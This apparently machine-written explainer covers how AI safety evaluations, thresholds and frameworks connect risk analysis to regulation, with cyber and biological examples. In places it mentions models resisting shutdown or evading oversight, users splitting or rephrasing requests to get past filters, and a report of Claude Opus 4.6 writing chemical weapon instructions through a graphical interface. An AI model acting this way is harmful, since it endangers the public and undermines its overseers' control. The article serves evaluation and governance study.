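# How AI safety evaluations connect risk analysis to governance

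## Why tests came to link risk analysis and governance

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, that is relevant to serious harm. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run these tests before release. Some governments run their own, and European law now requires testing for models trained with the most computing power. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

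Tests came to link risk analysis and governance because neither risk analysis nor law is specific enough to settle how a particular model should be released. Risk analysts describe what AI models in general might do. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, general-purpose models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Legislators set duties, such as the requirement in the European Union's AI Act that developers of the largest models assess and reduce severe risks. An official who had read both the report and the Act still could not determine whether a newly trained model should go on sale next month, or whether it would need a filter on biology questions.

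Somebody has to examine the model. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, separate the two activities that people tend to run together here. Risk assessment looks ahead: it names possible harms, their severity and likelihood, and what an organisation will accept. Evaluation is empirical, a check on whether failures occur, how often and under which conditions. Each is close to useless alone. A list of feared harms changes nothing until someone checks a model against it, and a model's score on a biology exam is just a number until someone has worked out which score should cause worry. (El Filali and Bedar write mostly about commercial software agents, but the division holds for weapons risks too.)

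### The chain, step by step

Getting from a feared harm to a legal obligation takes seven steps, each illustrated below with a simple case of biological misuse.

1. **Risk identification.** Developers, academics and government bodies start from expert consultation, forecasts, incident reports and experience with earlier models. They produce a list of harms worth investigating. One entry: a general-purpose model could help someone make a biological weapon.

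2. **Threat model.** The developer's risk team, often with outside specialists, takes that entry and works out an actor, a route and the damage. The actor here is a person with some science education and no laboratory experience who wants to make and release a known pathogen. Published information gets this person part of the way. Then the experiments fail, and nobody is at hand to explain why. The team ends up with a claim specific enough to be wrong: a model could do the explaining.

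3. **Threshold.** From the threat model, the developer (sometimes a regulator) derives a level of ability at which it must act. In this case the model would have to give a novice substantially more help towards a known biological threat than the novice could get without it. Making such a sentence measurable is hard.

4. **Test.** Evaluators inside the company, and sometimes outside it, take the threshold and the model and return a result. They might put laboratory questions to the model and compare its answers with those of experts. Or they might give some novices the model and others only ordinary tools, and watch who gets further. Anthropic ran trials with novices on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, alongside a public biology benchmark, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025); METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

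5. **Decision.** The company's leadership sets the result against the threshold and then releases, restricts, delays or stops. Suppose the tests cannot rule out real help to novices. The company adds filters, vets the customers who need advanced biology, guards the model's files against theft, and estimates how much risk is left. Out of this step come a release decision and, usually, a system card, the public document in which a developer reports its tests.

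6. **Outside check.** A third-party evaluator or a state institute takes the developer's evidence, and ideally the model as well, and gives a second opinion. In the example, biosecurity specialists try to coax the forbidden laboratory advice past the filters.

7. **Legal duty.** Legislators and regulators take what they know of these practices and turn some of them into obligations to test, document, report or mitigate. The company must then show an authority that it looked for biological misuse, what it found, and what it did.

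Real cases rarely follow this order. A statute may exist before the model does and require the testing, and Bengio and colleagues describe risk management as a cycle that people repeat throughout development and deployment. But the steps still depend on each other. If the threat model identifies the wrong obstacle, even a flawless test measures an ability that hardly matters. For example, a novice might fail for lack of materials, whatever advice he got. This mistake is a real possibility, since Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold novices back.

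### Capability, propensity and the risk that remains

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. The paper defines extreme risks as those that could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption. It calls for tests of capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries, and of propensity, meaning what it tends to do. For example, a capability test might check whether a model can diagnose a failed laboratory procedure, and a propensity test whether it refuses a stranger's request for that diagnosis, pursues goals that nobody gave it, or resists when its operators shut it down.

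Tests for misuse naturally start with capability, since the user supplies the harmful intent. Models learn in training to refuse some requests, but people can sometimes talk a model out of refusing or train the refusals away, and the underlying ability remains. Shevlane and colleagues therefore propose a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is badly aligned. Propensity matters more when no human wants the harm, as when a model acts against its own operators. Shevlane and colleagues expected propensity tests to be the hardest to build. A model's statement that it doesn't mind being switched off is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it.

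A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model's capabilities, such as refusals, filters on questions and answers, limits on access, and security against theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. In the biological case, a filter stops the plain request, but a patient user may split it into innocent-looking pieces, which Bengio and colleagues report still sometimes works. Residual risk can also differ sharply between two equally capable models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw access, but it cannot recall copies of a model it has published for download, and users can remove that model's protections more easily.

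### From a diagram to company policy

Shevlane and colleagues opened their paper with a diagram that has shaped the field since. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) explains it for general readers. The diagram shows tests for dangerous capabilities and for alignment on the left. One arrow leads from these tests to risk assessment, and another leads from risk assessment to governance, which has four intended outcomes: responsible training, responsible deployment, transparency and appropriate security.

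The paper describes how a developer should respond to a bad result at each stage. If a smaller, earlier model shows warning signs, the developer can delay the large training run, change the training method, or train a weaker model. Before release, it can withhold the model or limit the planned release. It then widens access gradually as evidence accumulates, and tests again when users find new techniques or an update makes the model more powerful. The paper also calls for tests before some internal uses, because a model that writes code for AI researchers could insert vulnerabilities into that code.

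In May 2023, using tests to link risk analysis and governance was mostly a proposal. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread copies of themselves, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on hacking and on buying certain chemicals. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that very few existing evaluations targeted extreme risks.

Governments took up the idea quickly. On 27 October 2023, days before the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), an explicitly non-mandatory menu of nine practices for leading developers. The first practice, "responsible capability scaling", covers most of the chain from risk analysis to governance. Developers should set risk thresholds in advance, fix the mitigations for each, reassess the residual risk once the mitigations are in place, and prepare to pause if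 they are not. They should tell the government when a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment. The government also wanted thresholds to be specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. It conceded that the science was too young for any set of tests to catch every risk reliably, and advised developers to use expert forecasts and unexpected findings too.

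Sixteen companies, from Amazon and OpenAI to Naver in South Korea and Zhipu in China, agreed to a set of safety commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024, according to AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to assess whether a model had reached it, and to proceed only if the residual risk stayed below it. If no mitigation could keep the risk below that point, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary, and the companies set the thresholds themselves, with outside input. But the text requires that someone be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which in practice means a test when developers define the threshold by capability. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen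 work on severe AI risks* reports that twenty-seven nations agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds, including for biological and chemical weapons.

Each company had also committed to publish a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks it tests for and what it will do at each threshold. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories by then, so twelve of the twenty had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, and most include if-then commitments,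 which are promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a threshold. The frameworks have affected some releases. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons.

### What else could have done the job

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the main alternative to a test as a trigger for action. One NVIDIA A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, or roughly 53,000 such chips running for a week. The United States set a threshold of 10²⁶ in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which has since been revoked.

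A rule based on training compute has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and the cloud provider can confirm it without seeing trade secrets. A company that cuts its compute to avoid the rule will usually get a weaker model. Small firms are mostly exempt because they can't afford enough compute to be covered.

But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should therefore not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A count of operations does not show whether a model is good at virology or poetry, so it cannot guide the choice of safeguards. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should be a first filter for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny,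 and that capability tests should help determine the mitigations. The EU's rule works roughly this way. If a model is above the compute threshold, its developer must notify the European Commission, run evaluations, and assess and mitigate the risks.

Their advice to count only the main training run is now outdated. They gave it partly because later refinement usually used only around 1% of the compute. But Bengio and colleagues report that gains now come increasingly from that refinement and from extra computing while the model answers, and a threshold on the main run counts neither.

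Liability, by contrast, makes the developer pay after the harm has happened. Some experts expect it to protect victims considerably, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives a company reason to be careful. But Bengio and colleagues note that liability is difficult to apply because harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice, companies do not publish full information about their risk management, and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, whoever built the application, and the user. After a biological attack, compensation would come too late, and the damages could exceed anything a company can pay. Even where liability works, a company that fears it would want to know beforehand whether its model is dangerous, and would need something like a test to find out.

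Licensing would give the decision to a public authority. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that in a mature system a risky training run could require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. They pointed to drugs and commercial airliners, where safety rules rely on tools for assessing each new product. An authority that grants licences needs evidence to judge applications, so licensing would still require evaluations.

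Tests became the link between risk analysis and governance largely because they examine the particular model, can do so before anyone is hurt, and can distinguish one danger from another. They also suited legislators who did not want to write technical detail into law. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and El Filali and Bedar observe that it offers little further guidance. They consider this sensible in a field that changes so quickly, but it leaves developers to work out what an adequate test is. Companies then choose different methods, so a regulator comparing biological-risk results from two of them may be unable to tell which model is more dangerous.

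## Turning a risk into a testable threshold

Two developers' results are comparable only if they test for the same thing. Turning a phrase such as "AI-assisted cyberattacks" into a test means narrowing it in several steps, and competent people could choose differently at each step.

### From a list of harms to a scenario

Lists of AI risks are easy to find. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that collects and classifies risks from earlier publications. Another taxonomy, AIR 2024, has 314 categories drawn from government regulations and company policies.

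Both are useful for checking that nobody has forgotten a whole area of harm. But an entry for cyberattacks leaves open who attacks, what they attack, how a model helps them and how much damage follows, and each answer changes what an evaluator should measure. An amateur who sends fraudulent emails needs fluent, personal text, while a team that wants to damage a power station needs expertise in industrial control equipment. A model might be excellent at providing the first and useless for the second, even though one category can cover both attacks.

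Evaluators can skip the intermediate steps and write test questions directly from the taxonomy. AIR-Bench does this for AIR 2024. It contains harmful requests for each category, and evaluators count how often a model refuses them. This gives quick, broad coverage of how models respond to harmful requests, but very little information about how much an answer would have helped the person asking, which matters a great deal for severe misuse.

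The usual next step is to cut most of the list and keep only the severe risks. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, focuses on four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model.

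Each of these is still far too broad. In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method for narrowing them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides cyber offence by actor, target and type of attack, and its example categories yield 560 combinations. The method drops unrealistic combinations (hobbyists rarely attack well-guarded defence targets), favours those with a record of real incidents, and keeps those where a model would plausibly help. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), ended up with nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

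The preference for a historical record is a limitation, because attacks that only become possible with AI have no such record. The methodology paper therefore allows a few novel elements, but Murray and colleagues accept that a wholly new kind of attack would need a different approach.

### The hardest step for the attacker

Consider an invented scenario. A criminal group wants to black out a region by damaging equipment at an electricity company. It has to get into the company's office network, cross from there into the separate network that runs the machinery, avoid detection for long enough, and write a program that actually damages the equipment. Suppose the group has a 50% chance at each of the first three steps, given that it has managed the ones before, and a 4% chance at the last. It needs all four, so the probabilities multiply:

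0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.005, or 0.5%

A model that made the group certain to get into the office network would raise its overall chance of success to 1%. A model that tripled its chance at the last step, to 12%, would raise the overall chance to 1.5%, even though the group would still fail at that step about seven times in eight. The chance of success at each of the first three steps can at most double, because a probability can't exceed one, while the chance at the last step could increase by a factor of 25. So a developer should look most closely at the step where attackers mostly fail today.

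Real threat models have more steps. Murray and colleagues build theirs from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to the final damage. For each tactic whose failure would stop the attack, they estimate the chance of success given success at the previous one. They acknowledge that treating each step as either a success or a failure is a simplification, since a real intruder might get in but leave traces that cause trouble later.

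Analysts can also look for the hardest step by comparing costs instead of multiplying probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) treat any step that takes at least 10% of a cyberattack's total resources as a bottleneck, then measure how much AI lowers its cost. The two methods could identify different bottlenecks. For example, a step might be expensive but reliable, so making it cheaper would produce more attacks without making any single attack more likely to succeed.

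Suppose specialists agree that the damaging program is the bottleneck in the electricity example. The developer can then write a capability threshold, which the model crosses if it enables a group with ordinary hacking skills and no industrial experience to write a program that damages the kind of control equipment electricity companies use. To test this, evaluators set up the equipment in a laboratory, recruit people with matching skills, give half of them the model, and count how many in each half succeed within a fixed time. In a cheaper version, the model attempts the task alone.

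Somebody still has to decide which result counts as crossing the threshold, such as a doubling or tripling of the success rate. The threat model identifies which ability matters, but where to set the limit depends on how much harm people are willing to accept.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold sets a direct limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* takes its examples from older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An equivalent for AI might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may increase the chance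 that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

There is a good case for risk thresholds. They limit risk itself, which is what people care about, and they let a company compare very different dangers and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself later that whatever risk it found is tolerable. And because a risk threshold leaves the choice of safeguards open, it doesn't lock in measures that may soon look premature.

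Using a risk threshold requires someone to estimate the risk, which is difficult for AI. Aviation engineers can support a figure of one failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying, only because they can measure how often individual parts fail. Nobody has comparable measurements for a criminal group using a chatbot. Koessler and her co-authors consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and add that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Setting the threshold also requires weighing harms against benefits, and deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count and what to do when all of these are uncertain.

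They therefore recommend a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use risk limits to work out which safety measures are adequate. No decision should follow mechanically from the risk estimate or the limit. In the longer run, they want regulators to set the acceptable level of risk, since regulators have the most legitimacy to do so.

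Developers have mostly adopted the capability thresholds and left out the risk thresholds that were supposed to justify them, because a company can test whether a model writes a certain kind of program but not how many blackouts will follow. Murray and colleagues point out that if nobody estimates the risk, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it, or whether the safeguard is enough.

### What a new capability adds to expected harm

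A simple formula connects the two kinds of threshold:

added expected harm per year = attempts per year × change in success probability × damage per success

In the invented electricity example, suppose that groups make 20 attempts a year, that the model raises their chance of success from 0.5% to 1.5%, and that each success does $2 billion of damage. The added expected harm is 20 × 0.01 × $2 billion, or $400 million a year. This is a long-run average. Successful attacks would go from one every ten years to roughly one every three, so most years would still pass without any.

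Now suppose that nobody is sure about the number of attempts.

| Attempts per year (invented) | Added successes per year | Added expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | $100 million |
| 20 | 0.2 | $400 million |
| 80 | 0.8 | $1.6 billion |

The model and its test result are the same in every row. If a regulator had set a limit of $500 million a year, the model would pass with 5 or 20 attempts and fail with 80. No capability test could determine the number of attempts, which depends on how many groups want to cause blackouts and how many of them the police have caught. It also couldn't determine the damage per success, which depends on things like how quickly the electricity company can replace its equipment.

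The test informs the remaining quantity, the change in success probability, only indirectly. Suppose 10% of the unaided participants in the laboratory write a working program, and 30% of those with the model do. Somebody then has to judge that this corresponds to a rise from 4% to 12% for real criminals, who work on equipment they have never seen and may be less skilled or less patient than the volunteers. The overall figure of 1.5% also depends on the 50% estimates for the other three steps, which the laboratory test didn't measure.

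The formula is a simplification because it holds attempts and damage fixed. A model that makes an attack easier may well attract new attackers. If attempts also doubled to 40 a year, expected annual harm would rise from $200 million (20 × 0.5% × $2 billion) to $1.2 billion (40 × 1.5% × $2 billion). The model would then add $1 billion a year, two and a half times the formula's estimate.

### Estimating the other factors

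In two papers, SaferAI tries to put numbers on all of these factors. It splits attempts per year into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes, which gives four factors to estimate: actors, attempts per actor, probability of success, and damage. The researchers first estimate each factor assuming AI gives attackers no real help, and then ask how a model of a given ability would change it.

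The most detailed scenario from Murray and colleagues concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The attackers are gangs of about ten people, and the victims are companies with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. To estimate the number of gangs, they start with the larger criminal operators that rent out ransomware. They assume that three big operators have 150 affiliated groups each and five smaller ones have 50 each, for a total of 700. They count roughly a third of these groups as gangs of the right size and round the number down to 200. They then assume that 40% of those gangs target companies of this size, that 40% of those both lock and steal the data, and that 29% of those break in through a software vulnerability, which leaves about ten gangs.

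Every percentage in this chain is debatable, and the researchers put the plausible range at 1 to 40 gangs. Their best estimate is that each gang makes 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the central estimates gives 2,000 attempts a year, while the low ends give 75 and the high ends 20,000. The two estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme together, but the spread is still much wider than the one in the invented table, even though this is a common crime for which security companies publish statistics every year.

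SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring, as evidence of what a model can do. Murray and colleagues consider trials with human participants more informative, but these trials are expensive, and their results apply only to the model tested and go out of date quickly. The cyber study relies on Cybench, which contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them.

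The researchers then ask security experts to estimate what this factor would be for attackers who had a model, if this task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them individually. In each draw, a computer picks random values from one expert's ranges and multiplies them to get a possible figure for yearly damage. Many draws together give a distribution of possible yearly damage.

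This work is slow. For the ransomware scenario, each expert had to make 50 judgments, estimating ten factors at five levels of ability, and nine of the 43 experts whom SaferAI approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. When they compared it with the human experts on ransomware, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the model's.

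In seven of the nine scenarios, the best models of October 2025 increased the expected damage. They decreased it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decrease partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges being narrower than the baseline's, which lowers the average when the baseline has a long upper tail. The decrease is therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

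No single one of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, and this is the finding most relevant to capability tests. In some scenarios the model mostly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mostly made attacks succeed more often or do more damage. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. Some of this may be an artefact, since probabilities are capped at one while quantities such as the number of gangs are not. Experts seem to be least sure of the factors that capability tests don't inform.

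The totals have other weaknesses. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet the largest increase came in amateur phishing, where the estimator had to infer skill at writing persuasive emails from skill at solving hacking puzzles. The models also leave out any response by defenders and any safeguards that would limit the AI's help to attackers. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for safeguards later, and its effect could be large. In the electricity example, if only one attempt in four got past the safeguards, the added harm would fall from $400 million to $100 million a year.

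One small experiment gives some reassurance about the baseline figures. Before sending a baseline model to an expert reviewer, the team replaced three of its twelve probabilities, and the reasons for them, with false ones. The reviewer objected to all three. The experiment used only one reviewer, though, and didn't test the harder judgment of what a benchmark score implies about crime.

SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, but argues for publishing them because people can find and fix errors in them. A reader who thinks that 70% of gangs steal data, rather than the 40% in the risk model, can change the figure and see how the total changes, which isn't possible with a statement that an AI model "significantly" increases risk.

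### Thresholds with no stated test

Few developers publish anything this explicit. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the dangers of advanced technology, compared eight companies' safety documents with the EU's Code of Practice. It found no clear mapping from thresholds to particular tests or scores in the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies run many tests, but outsiders have no rule for deciding which results cross a threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in its document that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a more precise list of weapons-related capabilities but shared it only with selected organisations.

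xAI had the opposite problem. Its framework contained numbers: the model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. But the Future of Life Institute found that neither figure was tied to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards. Without a scenario it is hard to know whether one in 20 is strict or lax. If the one answer explains the step where attackers usually fail, the 19 refusals don't help much.

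Meta published threat scenarios, with examples of the capabilities that would enable them, but withheld the detailed account of how each could unfold, citing security. The concern is legitimate, because a precise description of the hardest step in an attack can help someone carry it out. Developers could still show the details to a government institute without publishing them. The Institute found no safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

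The comparison covers documents dated between April and September 2025. Companies revise these fairly often, so the findings about Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta are best read as a record of their 2025 frameworks. The Institute's wider index of company safety practices has a newer edition, for summer 2026, with evidence collected up to 3 June of that year.

### Risks that common benchmarks miss

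Even when people agree on a list of risks, the available tests may not cover it. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well benchmarks cover the EU's Code of Practice, which lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities relevant to severe risk. They reviewed which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report in their public documents, and chose five that might test something on the Code's list. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether newer questions written by experts would cover the list better. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

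There were too many questions to sort by hand, so the researchers labelled a sample of 597 themselves and checked three language models against those labels. They then used the best one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the full set. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Most of the questions concerned a few familiar failings. In the average benchmark, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, meaning to state false things as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. One question can count towards both. Five questions tested autonomy, but no question in the set tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research on its own.

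Prandi and colleagues then judged which capabilities and propensities feed into each of the Code's four risks and added up the questions.

| Risk in the Code | Questions | Share of all questions | Largest group | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination (104,640) | Persuading or deceiving people: 642 |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | Using capabilities harmfully (1,857) | CBRN knowledge and reasoning: 17 |
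| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) | Offensive hacking: 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment (813) | Evading oversight: 0 |

These shares overstate the real coverage. The 88.2% for manipulation consists almost entirely of questions about hallucination and social bias. Many of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as hallucination, even though getting a date wrong in a history exam isn't manipulation. The 813 questions under misalignment are mostly philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. The totals also add up overlapping categories, so some questions may be counted more than once.

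The language model's accuracy is hardest to check where the gaps are largest, because a sample of 597 would probably contain none of the 17 questions on CBRN weapons. Still, classification errors are unlikely to explain a difference between zero questions and thousands. The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. The researchers' survey lists SecureBio, a biology benchmark, among those that OpenAI and Anthropic report, but they didn't include it in the final set. They also left out confidential tests by outside organisations such as METR. The results therefore show that popular general benchmarks can't support a claim to have assessed the Code's risks, but not that developers never test for those risks.

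A project from September 2026 starts with the risks and looks for benchmarks to match. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, a public website that rates AI models on the Code's four risks. The project uses MIT's risk repository to link these legal categories to tests. Each benchmark maps to a specific harm, and each harm to one of the four risks. Visitors can open a rating, see which benchmarks produced it, and judge the mapping for themselves.

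The version they describe tests 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. Models may have seen public benchmark questions during training, so the rating excludes responses to the original wording. The researchers reword each item, change its tone, reframe the request, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. They also place the request in a simulated workplace with instructions, documents and some pressure to comply. The website shows either the average score or a worst-case score, which counts only the model's weakest response to each item.

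All 18 models scored between 14 and 37 points lower in the worst case than on average, where higher scores mean safer behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88 to 73, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, fell from 72 to 36. For misuse, the worst case is arguably the better guide because an attacker can rephrase a request until one version works.

Rewording can also change what an item tests. A human rater compared 96 rewritten items with their originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage remains uneven. Of the 12,039 responses that both of their AI graders scored, 6,605 concerned manipulation and 550 concerned loss of control, although this count excludes items with fixed answers.

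The index also measures mainly what models are willing to do. Capability enters through a slider, which combines the safety score *s* with a measure of general ability *c*, both out of 100:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The visitor chooses the weight *w*, from 0, where only behaviour counts, to 1, where only ability counts. A model with a safety score of 80 and an ability of 50 would get 80 when *w* is 0, 50 when *w* is 1, and about 63 halfway between. Because *c* comes from a general index of intelligence, a model could lose points for cyber offence by improving at something unrelated to hacking.

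On behaviour alone, Llama 3.1 8B averages 72 and DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 60. Llama, the smaller model, complies with fewer harmful requests, but the scores don't measure how useful either model's help would be to an attacker. In the electricity example, the developer would still have to find out separately whether the model could write the damaging program.

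## What a test result can and cannot show

A developer can choose among four main kinds of test to assess whether a model could write the damaging program in the electricity example. The tests differ greatly in cost, and each supports a different claim.

The cheapest type of test is an automated question set. Evaluators give the model hundreds or thousands of fixed questions about industrial control equipment, and a program or another model marks the answers. In an agent task, the model gets tools, a goal and a simulated environment, and must do the work itself. Anthropic's engineers describe a coding version in which the model alternates between reasoning and using its tools, then automatic checks determine whether its software works. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model through misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questions.

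The laboratory trial with volunteers in the electricity example is a human uplift trial, usually the most expensive kind of test. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they already had. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, which took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time.

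| Test | Main cost | Claim that a success supports | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | Writing and checking questions | The model can answer questions like these | Whether the answers help anyone do anything |
| Agent task | Building the environment, computing | The model can do this task alone | Whether it could do so against a real target |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' time | At least one way to get harmful help exists | How easily real attackers would find it |
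| Human uplift trial | Months of work with many volunteers | The model helped these people succeed | Whether other people or newer models would do better |

A test result can mislead if the test lacks construct validity or external validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability evaluators say it measures, and external validity if its results carry over from test conditions to real ones. A quiz on control equipment has poor construct validity as a test of programming, because a model could know the manual by heart and still write code that crashes. An agent task would fix that, but it could still have poor external validity if real electricity companies guard their equipment better than the laboratory does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists construct validity among the open questions in AI measurement and notes that claims about an ability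 such as mathematical reasoning often don't match what the benchmark measures.

Claude Opus 4.6 presented Anthropic with a problem of external validity, meaning that test results from one setting may not hold in another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that the model wrote the instructions in pilot tests where it operated a computer through a graphical interface. It rarely or never did this kind of thing in text conversations. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, behaved similarly when using a graphical interface, so a developer relying on text-only tests would have missed the problem in both models.

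### One evaluation, step by step

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*. This guide for third-party evaluators covers automated evaluations, the cheapest kind of test. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US draft that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced on 30 January 2026 and that was open for comment until 31 March. NIST (2026) reports that members of the network met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025 and reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing. Both documents are advisory.

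Suppose an outside evaluator is testing whether a new model could explain to a novice why a laboratory procedure failed. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

**Objective.** The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test. Here, a regulator wants to know whether the model needs a filter on biology questions, so the evaluator should look for the best performance that a determined user could get. A university choosing a laboratory assistant would care more about typical performance, and would want the test to leave the model's safeguards on. A broader NIST draft from August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, also begins with an organisation's objectives and sets out a four-stage method for building a custom assessment from them.

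Evaluators next define precisely what the test should measure (the construct), such as "naming the cause of a failed procedure from a novice's description". The network advises them to state what they exclude, such as whether the novice has steady hands, and to measure component skills separately. A model might know the procedure perfectly but be very bad at interpreting a blurry photograph, and a single score would hide this.

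**Item choice.** The evaluator surveys existing benchmarks, reads some of the questions, and checks how hard they are, how people score on them, and whether models may have seen them in training. The best available set might be questions that experts wrote in technical language. Novices don't describe their failures that way, so the questions are related to the construct but don't measure it directly, and the evaluator needs some evidence for the connection. Suppose 200 questions are suitable.

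**Elicitation** means drawing out a model's best performance before measuring it. The evaluator might rewrite the instructions, let the model reason for longer, or switch off safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The choice of host also matters because some providers run degraded versions, and the network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores.

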